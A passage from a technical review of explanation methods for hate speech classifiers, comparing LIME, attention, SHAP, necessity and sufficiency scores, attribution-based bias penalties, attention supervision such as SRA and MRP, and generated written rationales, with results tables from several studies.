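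The figures only partly support Mathew and colleagues' conclusion that LIME seems to be the more faithful method. On comprehensiveness, attention scores slightly better with BERT, and LIME scores slightly better with the recurrent network. On sufficiency, LIME scores better with both models if lower is always better, but attention scores better with the recurrent network if the target is zero. The clearest result is sufficiency with BERT, where keeping only LIME's top five words lowers the probability by less than one percentage point on average, compared with almost six points for attention's top five. LIME's small average could still combine large falls on some posts with rises on others.

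The paper reports a single value for each combination and doesn't show how much the values vary across training runs or LIME samples. Attention's lead of 0.011 in comprehensiveness on BERT might therefore reverse with retraining. The tests also suit LIME, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how the classifier behaves when words are missing, and LIME fits its scores to that same behaviour. This makes it more surprising that attention does about as well on comprehensiveness. An average over the test set also cannot show which method is right about a mild sentence with no slur in it. The plausibility scores do not consistently favour either method. Token F1 is higher for attention on BERT (0.497 against 0.468) and for LIME on the recurrent network (0.386 against 0.369).

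### Filling the gaps with likely words

Deleting "can't stand" from the running example leaves "I really women like you." Few people would post that, and a classifier trained on real posts may respond to the broken grammar as much as to the missing phrase. This problem affects occlusion, LIME, SHAP and the two ERASER measures. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because a point halfway between the embeddings of padding and "women" does not represent any word.

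In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) rejected two simple ways to replace a deleted word. The first is to use BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. BERT learned to handle masks before it was trained on hate speech, and the later training may have changed how it responds to them. The second is to have BERT fill the gap, but it predicts the original word about half the time. The text and the output then stay the same, so a predictable word looks unimportant.

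They instead used a version of GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and trained it only on posts that people had labelled neutral. A generator trained on all posts might fill the gaps around "women" with abuse. The classifier would then correctly label the new text hateful, but the method would attribute that label to "women" rather than to the added abuse.

From the refilled texts they calculate two scores for each word:

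necessity = P( f(c with a′ in place of a) = y′ | c contains a, f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with a in place of a′) = y | c contains a′, f(c) = y′ )

In these formulas, a is the word, a′ is a replacement, c is a text similar to the post, y is the label "hateful" and y′ is the other label. Necessity is high if replacing the word usually removes the label. Sufficiency is high if putting the word into other texts usually produces the label. (In ERASER, a *low* sufficiency score means that the marked words are enough.) The program estimates both from about 100 refilled versions per word. It uses versions that replace the word to estimate necessity, and versions that keep the word but replace others to estimate sufficiency. This simplifies the formulas by dropping the requirement that the classifier gave c a particular label beforehand.

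Necessity and sufficiency measure different ways a word can contribute to a classifier's decision. In "I hate women", the identity term should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is harmless. A slur could reasonably be sufficient on its own. A mild phrase like "can't stand" should score like the identity term, since "can't stand cauliflower" is harmless. A single importance score may not distinguish a word that correctly completes an insult from one that triggers the classifier wherever it appears.

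The difference is visible in one classifier's scores for two versions of a HateCheck sentence. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" has a necessity of 0.99 and "disgust" 0.96, and neither has a sufficiency above 0.37. With "Muslims" in place of "women", the identity term scores 1 on both measures and the necessity of "disgust" drops to 0.2, so the classifier labels the second sentence hateful almost regardless of that word.

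Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using either a "hate" label or a broader "abuse" label. They calculated the scores for each classifier on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences, then checked how often it wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups.

| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
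|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Classifiers with higher sufficiency almost always had higher error rates, though for women, the one of the two Vidgen classifiers with higher sufficiency had the lower error rate. Low necessity predicts a different error, flagging insults aimed at objects. The Founta classifier trained on abuse had the lowest necessity for both groups (0.54 for women) and flagged 37% of these insults in HateCheck, which include the cauliflower sentence. The Vidgen classifier trained on hate had a necessity of 0.96 for women and flagged none of them.

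SHAP and LIME missed some of these differences. SHAP gave "Muslims" a score of 0.39 in one classifier and 0.37 in another, although the first wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the second 22%. LIME's average score for "Muslims" was −0.002 in a classifier with a 78% error rate. All of LIME's averages in this test were between −0.032 and 0.087. These values are oddly small for sentences of a few words, so the default settings may be partly responsible.

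The success of the sufficiency score is also less surprising given how it is calculated. The program puts "Muslims" into mostly neutral text and checks whether the classifier still outputs "hateful", which is close to what HateCheck tests directly with its harmless sentences. The score's practical advantage is that a developer can find the fault from a post that the classifier labelled correctly, and can read the refilled texts to judge whether to trust the score. Some of those texts are good ("I hate surprises"), but Balkır and colleagues found that the quality was mixed and fell as the number of gaps rose.

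### Penalising identity terms during training

If an attribution score shows that a classifier relies too much on identity terms, developers can train the classifier to lower that score. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which masks a word and averages the effect over many versions of its surroundings:

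φ(w) = E[ s(x) − s(x∖w) ]

Here s is the raw score for hate minus the raw score for non-hate, and a language model supplies alternative words around w. Averaging in this way estimates what the word contributes by itself, apart from its neighbours. Kennedy and colleagues added the squared scores of all identity terms in a post to the usual training loss L′:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

The penalty discourages a classifier from treating "Muslim" as evidence of hate in every context, but still lets it use "Muslim" in combination with other words. Deleting identity terms from all the training and test posts instead would prevent the classifier from learning such combinations.

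They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful, and used a list of 25 identity terms. To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the same terms and assumed that none were hateful apart from quotations. Accuracy on these articles is therefore the share that the classifier did not flag.

| Training method | Recall on Gab (%) | F1 on Gab (%) | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
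|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Deleting the terms and applying the stronger penalty each cut false alarms by more than half, but deletion missed more of the hateful posts. The averages come from ten runs. F1 scores varied by one to three points between runs, so the apparent F1 gain from the weaker penalty is within the noise, but the drop in false alarms is more convincing.

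After the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average importance, and "poisoned" and "blamed" entered the top twenty. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned from context. But "alive" and "stayed" also entered the top twenty, with "stayed" rising 5,606 places. Neither word has much to do with hate, so the classifier may have replaced some accidental cues with others.

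Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment and judged that they had reproduced two of the paper's four main claims. Their scores on Gab were lower throughout, but the penalty still raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and accuracy on the news articles from 70.5 to 74.6. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the strong penalty lowered news accuracy from 91.9 to 90.9, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3 to 95.4. The method's benefit seems to depend on how biased the original classifier was.

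### Attribution as a test for bias

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of attribution and bias in hate speech detection. The researchers tested 16 variants of explanation methods, including occlusion, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and attention, but not LIME. They applied these to the encoders BERT and RoBERTa and to three LLMs (Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B), which answered yes or no when asked whether a comment was toxic. The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets and mentioned groups defined by race, gender or religion. The researchers excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason for a toxic label.

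They measured bias by swapping one group for another. If x mentions one group and x^(g′) is the same comment about group g′, the individual unfairness of the prediction is

IU(x) = | f(x) − average over g′ of f(x^(g′)) |

where f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for x. For each explanation they took the identity term with the largest score, positive or negative, and calculated how well these scores correlated with unfairness across comments. A high correlation means that a reviewer could use the explanation to find biased predictions without having to write swapped versions.

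For race on Civil Comments, occlusion reached a correlation of 0.62 on BERT, or 0.66 with the signs removed. Attention also reached 0.62, integrated gradients with the L2 norm 0.57 and Kernel SHAP 0.21. On Qwen3-4B, the best methods were gradient variants with the L2 norm, at about 0.32, while attention dropped to 0.14 and Kernel SHAP to 0.02. Averaging the numbers for each token usually did worse than taking their L2 norm. For plain gradients on BERT, averaging gave 0.06 and the L2 norm gave 0.50. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to get the direction of each word's contribution right. Occlusion has an advantage in this comparison because removing an identity term is similar to swapping it. It was slow on the LLM, taking 4.2 seconds per comment compared with 0.24 for a plain gradient.

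The methods worked nearly as well when the list of gender terms shrank from 222 words per gender to a few pronouns. Qwen3-4B's assessments of its own answers were much less useful. When prompted to state whether racial stereotypes had influenced its answers, the model output "yes" for only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest. The words it picked out were also a weaker guide than gradient scores.

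Wang and colleagues also found no clear link between how faithful a method was and how well it detected bias. On BERT, DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution through the layers, had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency but a bias correlation of only 0.40. Occlusion without signs had the highest correlation but almost the lowest comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness was low because ignoring signs puts words that count against the label among the top words with those that support it, and deleting both kinds together cancels much of the effect. More generally, comprehensiveness depends on all the top-ranked words, while the bias test depends only on identity terms.

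The finding is less solid for Qwen3-4B. Seven of the fifteen methods tested on it had a comprehensiveness above 12 points. Six of those had correlations of at least 0.25, but the seventh, integrated gradients with averaging, had a correlation of 0.04 despite a comprehensiveness of 14.2. None of the other eight methods had a correlation above 0.17. These results cover only race on one dataset. They show that a developer shouldn't pick a method for bias checks on its faithfulness scores alone, but not that those scores are unrelated to how well a method works for this purpose.

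In a small study, six people rated how much race bias appeared to have influenced 48 predictions. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when they saw unsigned occlusion scores and at 0.40 when they saw attention-based explanations. They found a gradient method with the L2 norm the easiest to interpret, but the correlation was only 0.12 when they used it.

Attribution was much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each encoder and four prompts for each LLM by their average reliance on identity terms. No attribution method consistently did as well as swapping groups in a few hundred validation comments and measuring unfairness directly. This simpler approach ranked the LLM prompts perfectly. Attribution scores from differently trained models may not be on a common scale, so a model with lower scores isn't necessarily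 fairer.

To reduce bias, they added a penalty like that of Kennedy and colleagues and tested it with most of the methods. It consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. With integrated gradients on BERT, the gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the same method widened the gap in false alarms from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when they chose the penalty's strength to minimise that gap. Penalties based on attention and on gradients multiplied by the input (with the L2 norm) gave the best overall balance.

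A model trained this way might only have learned to keep identity terms out of its explanations, as Pruthi and colleagues' models did with attention. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the bias detection test on the BERT models they had penalised for race. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods still detected unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention became much worse at detecting them, especially in models whose penalty was applied to attention.

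## Training attention to match human highlights

Developers can train a classifier's attention towards the words that people highlighted as their reasons, whereas penalties on identity terms discourage it from relying on certain words. The resulting heatmap takes no extra computation and should look sensible to a moderator. It explains the decision better only if the decision changes along with the attention, and the published results show little sign of that.

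### Three training methods

Mathew and colleagues built a target for attention from the highlights of all the workers who marked a post. Each word gets a value h_i, the share of workers who marked it, and a softmax turns these values into proportions:

t_i = exp(h_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(h_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours marked words. Suppose again that three workers mark "can't stand women", "women like you" and "women" in the running example. With τ at 1, "women" gets 0.26 of the target and "really", which nobody marked, still gets 0.10. With τ at 0.2, the figures are 0.86 and 0.006. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, so every word in them gets an equal share. Training then minimises

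L = L_label − λ Σ_i t_i log a_i

where L_label is the usual classification loss and a_i is the special marker's attention to word i in BERT's last layer. The second term is the cross-entropy between target and attention. Mathew and colleagues set λ to 100 because that gave the best classification scores.

Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, pointed out a flaw in this target. If the workers mark nearly every word of a hateful post, the target is almost uniform, as it is for a normal post. This is most likely with implicit hate, where the meaning is spread over the whole sentence.

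Their alternative, Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP), has two stages and puts no target on attention at all. In the first stage, BERT receives a post together with the majority's highlights for about half of its words, and learns to predict the hidden ones:

L_MRP = −Σ_{i∈M} log p(r_i | post, visible highlights)

M is the set of words whose highlights are hidden, and r_i is 1 if the majority marked word i and 0 if not. In the running example, the majority marked only "women". The input might show that "stand" and "like" are unmarked, and BERT would have to predict whether "women" is marked. In the second stage, BERT starts from the parameters it learned in the first and trains on the labels alone. The finished classifier never receives highlights as input.

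Eilertsen and colleagues returned to attention with Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which uses a squared error on a single head:

L = L_label + α × (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − r_i)²

Here n is the number of tokens, a_i is the marker's attention to token i in layer 8, head 7, and r_i is 1 if at least half of the workers marked the token. The weight α is 10 in the main experiments. The second term applies only to offensive and hateful posts, so it doesn't constrain the head on normal posts. Because attention weights sum to 1, the weights on marked tokens can't all reach 1 when there are several. The error is smallest when the head divides its attention equally among the marked tokens and gives none to the others.

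### Agreement and faithfulness

These are the HateXplain results for each type of training. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the word scores rank marked words above unmarked ones, without a fixed cut-off.

| Training | Word scores from | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
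| Labels only | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| HateXplain | attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| HateXplain | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| MRP | attention | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| MRP | LIME | 0.129 | 0.501 | 0.792 | 0.483 | −0.012 |
| SRA | attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well after HateXplain's training than before it. The same training improved the match in the recurrent network, where Token F1 for attention rose from 0.369 to 0.506. That network has only one attention layer, and everything the classifier uses passes through it. Even there, comprehensiveness hardly changed (0.278 to 0.281).

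SRA's IoU F1 is about four times that of ordinary BERT. Its comprehensiveness is 0.030 lower, but this does not show that SRA made attention less faithful. The gap is not much larger than the variation between SRA's own training runs (a standard deviation of 0.019 over five runs), and the figure for ordinary BERT has no measure of variation. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to just below zero. Still, the large gain in agreement with human highlights did not bring a comparable gain in faithfulness.

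Even the gain in agreement depends on the measure. SRA's AUPRC is slightly below ordinary BERT's, so its attention is no better at ranking the words that people marked above the rest. But SRA concentrates its attention on a few words, which helps on measures that need a cut-off. People also marked 94% of the tokens that SRA marks, although SRA marks only 58% of the tokens that people did.

The two HateXplain rows are the clearest evidence that attention can stop reflecting which words the decision depends on. In ordinary BERT, removing attention's top five words had slightly more effect than removing LIME's. After training with highlights, removing LIME's five had clearly more effect (0.500 against 0.424). Keeping only attention's five words lowered the probability by 16 points on average, while keeping only LIME's lowered it by less than half a point. So the classifier depended on a few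 words, and LIME identified them more often than the attention that Mathew and colleagues had trained to mark the important ones. Deletion tests are biased towards LIME, but this was also true before the extra training, so the bias probably doesn't explain the change.

Mathew and colleagues reported that raising λ improved plausibility and sufficiency but reduced comprehensiveness. They also noted that LIME's explanations of BERT became more faithful but less plausible with attention supervision.

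Of the three methods, only MRP has higher comprehensiveness than ordinary BERT for both attention and LIME. Its first stage trains every layer to predict the highlights, which may have changed which words the whole network uses. As a control, Kim and colleagues gave another BERT extra training on the same posts, but had it predict hidden words instead of hidden highlights. Its comprehensiveness for attention was only 0.401, so extra training on the posts doesn't explain MRP's 0.479. But these are small differences between single values.

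### One head among 144

BERT has 144 attention heads, and SRA trains one row of attention weights in one of them. Three more layers follow that head's layer (the paper numbers layers from zero), and residual connections carry information past every head. The head could therefore learn to give high weight to the words people would mark while the classifier still relies on other heads for its decision, much as it did before.

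The experiments with different values of α fit this reading. Without supervision, the head's attention had an IoU F1 of 0.019 with the highlights. This rose to 0.397 at α = 0.05 and was 0.572 at α = 100. Over the same range, the macro F1 for classification (the average over the three classes) stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend. If this head's attention strongly influenced the label, such a large change in where it points would probably have affected the classifier's performance more.

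The choice of head to train also makes little difference. Every head in layer 8 reached an IoU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, and it is robust as a way to produce plausible highlights. But heads in an ordinary BERT serve different functions, and if any of them can be trained to match human highlights without affecting classification, those highlights may have little to do with how the classifier works.

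In one of the paper's examples, a post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. SRA shifted attention to the words in the comparison, as the annotators had done, and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the classifier still wrongly labeled the post "offensive", with a probability of 60%. In another example, a friendly post uses a reclaimed slur, and the classifier correctly labels it as not offensive. The attention head gave 99% of its attention to the two pieces of the slur, which is useless as an explanation of why the post is harmless. The model's representation of the slur may already include information from the friendly words around it, but a moderator couldn't tell that from the heatmap.

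Eilertsen and colleagues claim more than this. They describe SRA's explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned" and say the method improves both interpretability and fairness. The better sufficiency score supports their claim about faithfulness. They interpret the moderate comprehensiveness score as a sign that the model uses both the highlighted words and the wider context. This explanation is possible, but a decision that bypasses the head would produce the same score.

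The fairness claim is weaker. SRA scored 0.835 on a measure of how well a classifier separates toxic posts about a group from normal posts that don't mention it, compared with 0.763 for HateXplain's supervised BERT. But Eilertsen and colleagues' own BERT scored 0.817 without any attention supervision, so most of the advantage did not come from SRA. On a second measure, which covers toxic and normal posts about the same group, their BERT scored 0.717 without supervision and 0.712 with it. HateXplain's training appears to have reduced bias more, raising this second score from 0.762 to 0.807 in Mathew and colleagues' tests. MRP reached 0.815, but the control model trained on hidden words reached 0.790, so part of MRP's gain probably came from additional training.

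Several experiments could show whether the classifier makes its decisions without relying on the trained head. The simplest is to measure comprehensiveness for layer 8, head 7 before and after SRA. The table uses last-layer attention for ordinary BERT, and this head may well have scored much lower before SRA. If so, SRA made the head's attention more faithful, though no more faithful than BERT's last-layer attention already was. A more direct test would set the head's output to zero and count how many labels change. Researchers could also run LIME or occlusion on the SRA model. If these methods picked out the same words as the trained head, that would be good evidence for Eilertsen and colleagues' view.

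SRA also awkwardly resembles an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, which trained attention away from gender words that a classifier still used. SRA has a different aim, which is to train attention towards the words people highlighted, but in both cases the training changes the heatmap and leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

### Portuguese comments

Eilertsen and colleagues repeated the experiment on HateBRXplain, which contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled each comment offensive or not offensive and highlighted their reasons in the text. They agreed with each other far more than HateXplain's workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights.

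SRA reached an IoU F1 of 0.716 with BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT. Without supervision, the same head had scored zero. But LIME and SHAP had already done quite well on models that never trained on highlights:

| Model and method | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau, LIME | 0.586 | 0.670 | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| BERTimbau, SHAP | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
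| PTT5, SHAP | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.616 | 0.008 |
| BERTimbau with SRA, attention | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

SHAP explanations of PTT5, a Portuguese text-to-text model, matched human highlights about as well as SRA did. On BERTimbau, LIME and SHAP had roughly twice SRA's comprehensiveness. This may mean that the trained head misses much of what drives the decision, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the LIME and SHAP figures come from an earlier study that used a 10% sample of the offensive comments. SRA's comprehensiveness also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.114.

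In Portuguese, stronger supervision may also make the classifier worse at separating offensive from harmless comments about the same group. Its score for this fell from about 0.90 without supervision to about 0.85 at α = 100, while macro F1 stayed at about 0.90.

### When annotators disagree

SRA and MRP both convert the workers' markings into a yes or no for each word. Muscato and colleagues call this a hard rationale and compare it with soft ones, which keep each word's share of the votes, and with the union of all the markings. For some soft versions of SRA, they replaced the squared error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

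L_highlights = Σ_i r_i log₂(r_i / a_i)

Here r_i is word i's share of all the markings on the post, and a_i is its share of the attention. The soft versions also train on the spread of the workers' labels instead of the majority label.

The case for keeping annotators' differences is strong on HateXplain, where Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU of only 0.35 between annotators, compared with 0.67 on HateBRXplain. IoU F1 requires an overlap above 0.5, so the highlights of a typical pair of HateXplain annotators would not count as a match. A model that scores well on this measure has learned to reproduce a compromise that few annotators may have chosen.

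The table gives the main SRA results. Label divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Highlights | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.180 |
| English | union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.124 |
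| English | soft, KL | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.120 |
| Portuguese | hard | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Portuguese | union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.063 |
| Portuguese | soft, KL | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.048 |

In English, soft highlights improved Token F1 and AUPRC and brought the predictions closer to the workers' votes, but lowered accuracy by about one point. In Portuguese, they improved label divergence but clearly worsened agreement with the highlights. This may be because the two experts mostly agreed, so there was little disagreement to preserve. The paper's general conclusion that both hard and soft measures favour softer highlights is therefore too broad.

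The source of the English improvement is also uncertain. The union model was trained on majority labels, like the hard model, yet it came almost as close to the workers' votes as the soft model did. The explanation scores in the hard rows are identical to those Eilertsen and colleagues published, while the other rows come from new runs with a single random seed. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how each team trained the models and extracted attention. The same applies to MRP, whose IoU F1 rises from the published 0.141 to 0.495 with union highlights. Muscato and colleagues averaged attention over all rows of the attention matrix for their English results, which alone could account for much of the rise.

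None of these changes raised comprehensiveness by more than about 0.01 over hard SRA in English. Muscato and colleagues also calculated a soft version of comprehensiveness, which weakens each word in proportion to its attention instead of deleting the top few. Across the Portuguese configurations, the correlation between the two versions was 0.01, so researchers could reach different conclusions about which training method is most faithful depending on which version they used.

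One example shows how hard it is to reproduce disagreement. Two of three workers labelled a post about immigration and Islam as hate speech, and the third labelled it as offensive. The soft model marked a wider range of words than the hard one, including "refugees" and "idiot", which only the third worker had marked. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3, nearly the reverse of the workers' vote.

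In a small study, five people rated the soft model's highlights on 40 posts, and they often disagreed. For a post that says girls are joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women", the model marked "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", among other words. Plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The participants also rated faithfulness, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't see what influenced a model, so these ratings are probably closer to a second plausibility rating.

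### Moral highlights

Highlighting "women" doesn't explain what is wrong with the sentence. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) asked experts to mark words that express a moral judgement and label the kind of judgement. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types in psychology. Their dataset of Brazilian Portuguese posts, HateBRMoralXplain, has categories for harm, fairness, purity, authority and loyalty, and one for posts without moral content. A post can belong to several categories. For a comment that foreigners only cause trouble and should go home, experts might mark "foreigners" and "go back to their country" and choose loyalty.

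The training method follows SRA, with moral highlights as the target for attention. The model learns to detect hate speech and, as a second task, to identify the moral categories. Vargas and colleagues report consistently better classification on both tasks, more plausible and faithful explanations, and stable fairness. They also report lower sufficiency, which is better, at least down to zero, and would mean that fewer words were enough to reproduce the decision. Their wording makes this sound like a drawback, because they say sufficiency decreases "although" explanations become more concise.

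The moral category could give a moderator a reason that a list of words cannot. But the same model predicts the category as a second output, and could get it right without using it to decide whether the post is hateful. As with SRA, deleting words or switching off the trained attention would test faithfulness better than measuring agreement with the experts.

### Spreading attention without highlights

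Human highlights are expensive, and most hate speech datasets don't have any. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, trained attention without them. Their method, EAR, is almost the reverse of SRA, because it encourages every token to spread its attention over more of the sentence. It averages a token's weights over the heads in a layer, applies softmax again, and calculates the entropy of the result:

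H_i = −Σ_j a_ij log a_ij

Entropy is high when a token's attention is spread over many words and low when it is concentrated on a few. The method then averages H_i over all tokens in each layer l and rewards high values in the training loss:

L = L_label − α Σ_l H^l

EAR is based on the idea that a classifier may learn to treat "girl" as a sign of abuse if its representation of that word includes little of the context. Unlike Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, EAR doesn't need a list of identity terms. It also acts on every layer, so the rest of the network is less likely to stay unchanged.

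To measure bias, Attanasio and colleagues used template sentences such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___", filled with different identity terms. The subgroup AUC measures how well a classifier separates the hateful sentences about a group from the harmless ones. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores about 50.

| Training data | Ordinary BERT | Identity-term penalty | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
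| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Several target groups, English | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.3 |

On the English misogyny data, EAR reduced bias about as much as the penalty did. EAR's weighted F1 on real tweets was 70.9, while the penalty lowered F1 from 69.6 to 57.4. The penalty also depended heavily on its list. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "women" and "woman" from the list, the penalty's subgroup AUC fell to 68.6, below that of ordinary BERT.

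The results on the other two datasets are less encouraging. In Italian, all three classifiers did slightly worse than guessing, so EAR's gain of 1.3 points has no practical value. On the data with several target groups, EAR improved the AUC, which means it ranked the sentences better, but it didn't give a usable cut-off between hateful and harmless ones. The classifier seems to have labelled most of the template sentences hateful. Its F1 for the hateful class was 67.5 and its weighted F1 was 40.1, close to the 66.7 and 33.3 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. Ordinary BERT might have been expected to make the same mistake, because 88% of the training posts were hateful, but its weighted F1 was higher, at 50.2.

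Attanasio and colleagues did not test whether EAR's attention explains individual decisions. A heatmap with weight spread over the whole sentence would probably be less useful to a moderator than an ordinary one. They also use entropy to inspect a classifier after normal training, by listing the words whose attention is narrowest on average. For the English misogyny data, the top ten include several slurs and obscenities, but also "girls", "shut" and "trying". A developer could use the list to find words to check, but Attanasio and colleagues recommend it only as a starting point because it depends on the dataset and can omit words that cause bias.

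## Generating written rationales for hate speech labels

The sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no abusive word or threat. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues point out in *Social Bias Frames* (2019) that most listeners will still take it to mean that women are less qualified. A heatmap could mark "lower our standards" and "women", but a written rationale is needed to state the insult, as is often the case with implicit hate.

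### Two datasets of implied meanings

Sap and colleagues collected the implied meanings of posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and known hate communities. For each post, three crowd workers judged whether it could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was lewd. If they thought a potentially offensive post was about a group, they named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes that the post implied, using simple patterns such as "women are ...". For "I really can't stand women like you", a worker might have written "women are unbearable".

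The corpus contains about 34,000 pairs of a group and an implied statement. The workers all lived in the US or Canada, and 82% were white. Their backgrounds matter more than they would for highlights, because an implied statement records what a particular reader took the post to mean. Workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51.

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) focused on implicit hate. They collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts and timelines of prominent US hate groups between 2015 and 2017, then removed those that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained listed slurs or swear words. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the rest and found 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets and 933 explicitly hateful ones. Expletives appear in 3.2% of the hateful tweets, compared with 69.8% in the Davidson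 dataset.

Three trained research assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six main types: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. After adding examples of the rarer types, ElSherief and colleagues had 6,346 tweets, and two annotators wrote the target and implied statement for each. One ironic tweet reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". Coming from a hate group, it implies that Disney hires only foreigners, or really only people who aren't white, but a classifier that receives only the text lacks this context.

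Sap and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue a post with its labels, then the targeted group, then the implied statement. The model reached an F1 of 78.8 at predicting whether a post was offensive, but often produced a poor implied statement. In one joke, a Black pupil misses the trash with a paper ball and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. Annotators recognised the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball. The model produced "black people are trash", which has the right group but the wrong stereotype. It generally did well when the implied statement shared words with the post, and otherwise tended to produce a generic stereotype.

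### Which comes first, the label or the reason

Let P be the post, C the label and R the written rationale. The probability of generating both can be split in two ways:

label first: p(C, R | P) = p(C | P) × p(R | P, C)

reason first: p(C, R | P) = p(R | P) × p(C | P, R)

A model can generate the label before or after the written rationale. Both orders are correct by the rules of probability, but if the label comes first, an operator could stop the model there without changing any decision. Sap and colleagues also tried a search that revised the labels to fit the generated text. This gives the text some influence over the labels, but it improved predictions only slightly.

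With the reason first, the label may or may not depend on it. Suppose that for the running example, a model writes about contempt for women in 80% of runs and then labels the post hateful with probability 0.95. In the other 20%, it writes about a personal quarrel, and the probability is 0.30 (all invented numbers). The overall probability of "hateful" is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

Here the rationale makes a large difference. If the probability were 0.82 after either rationale, the rationale would have no effect, but the overall result would be the same. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model whose rationale affects the label from one whose rationale doesn't. The same uncertainty applies to models trained with rewards to reason before they answer.

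Developers can also train one network on labels and rationales together, with either order of generation or with two separate outputs:

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

The second term changes parameters that the label depends on, so the rationales in the training data can improve the predicted labels. But this effect is on the network as a whole, and it doesn't mean that the rationale the model later writes for a post helped decide that post's label.

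### HARE

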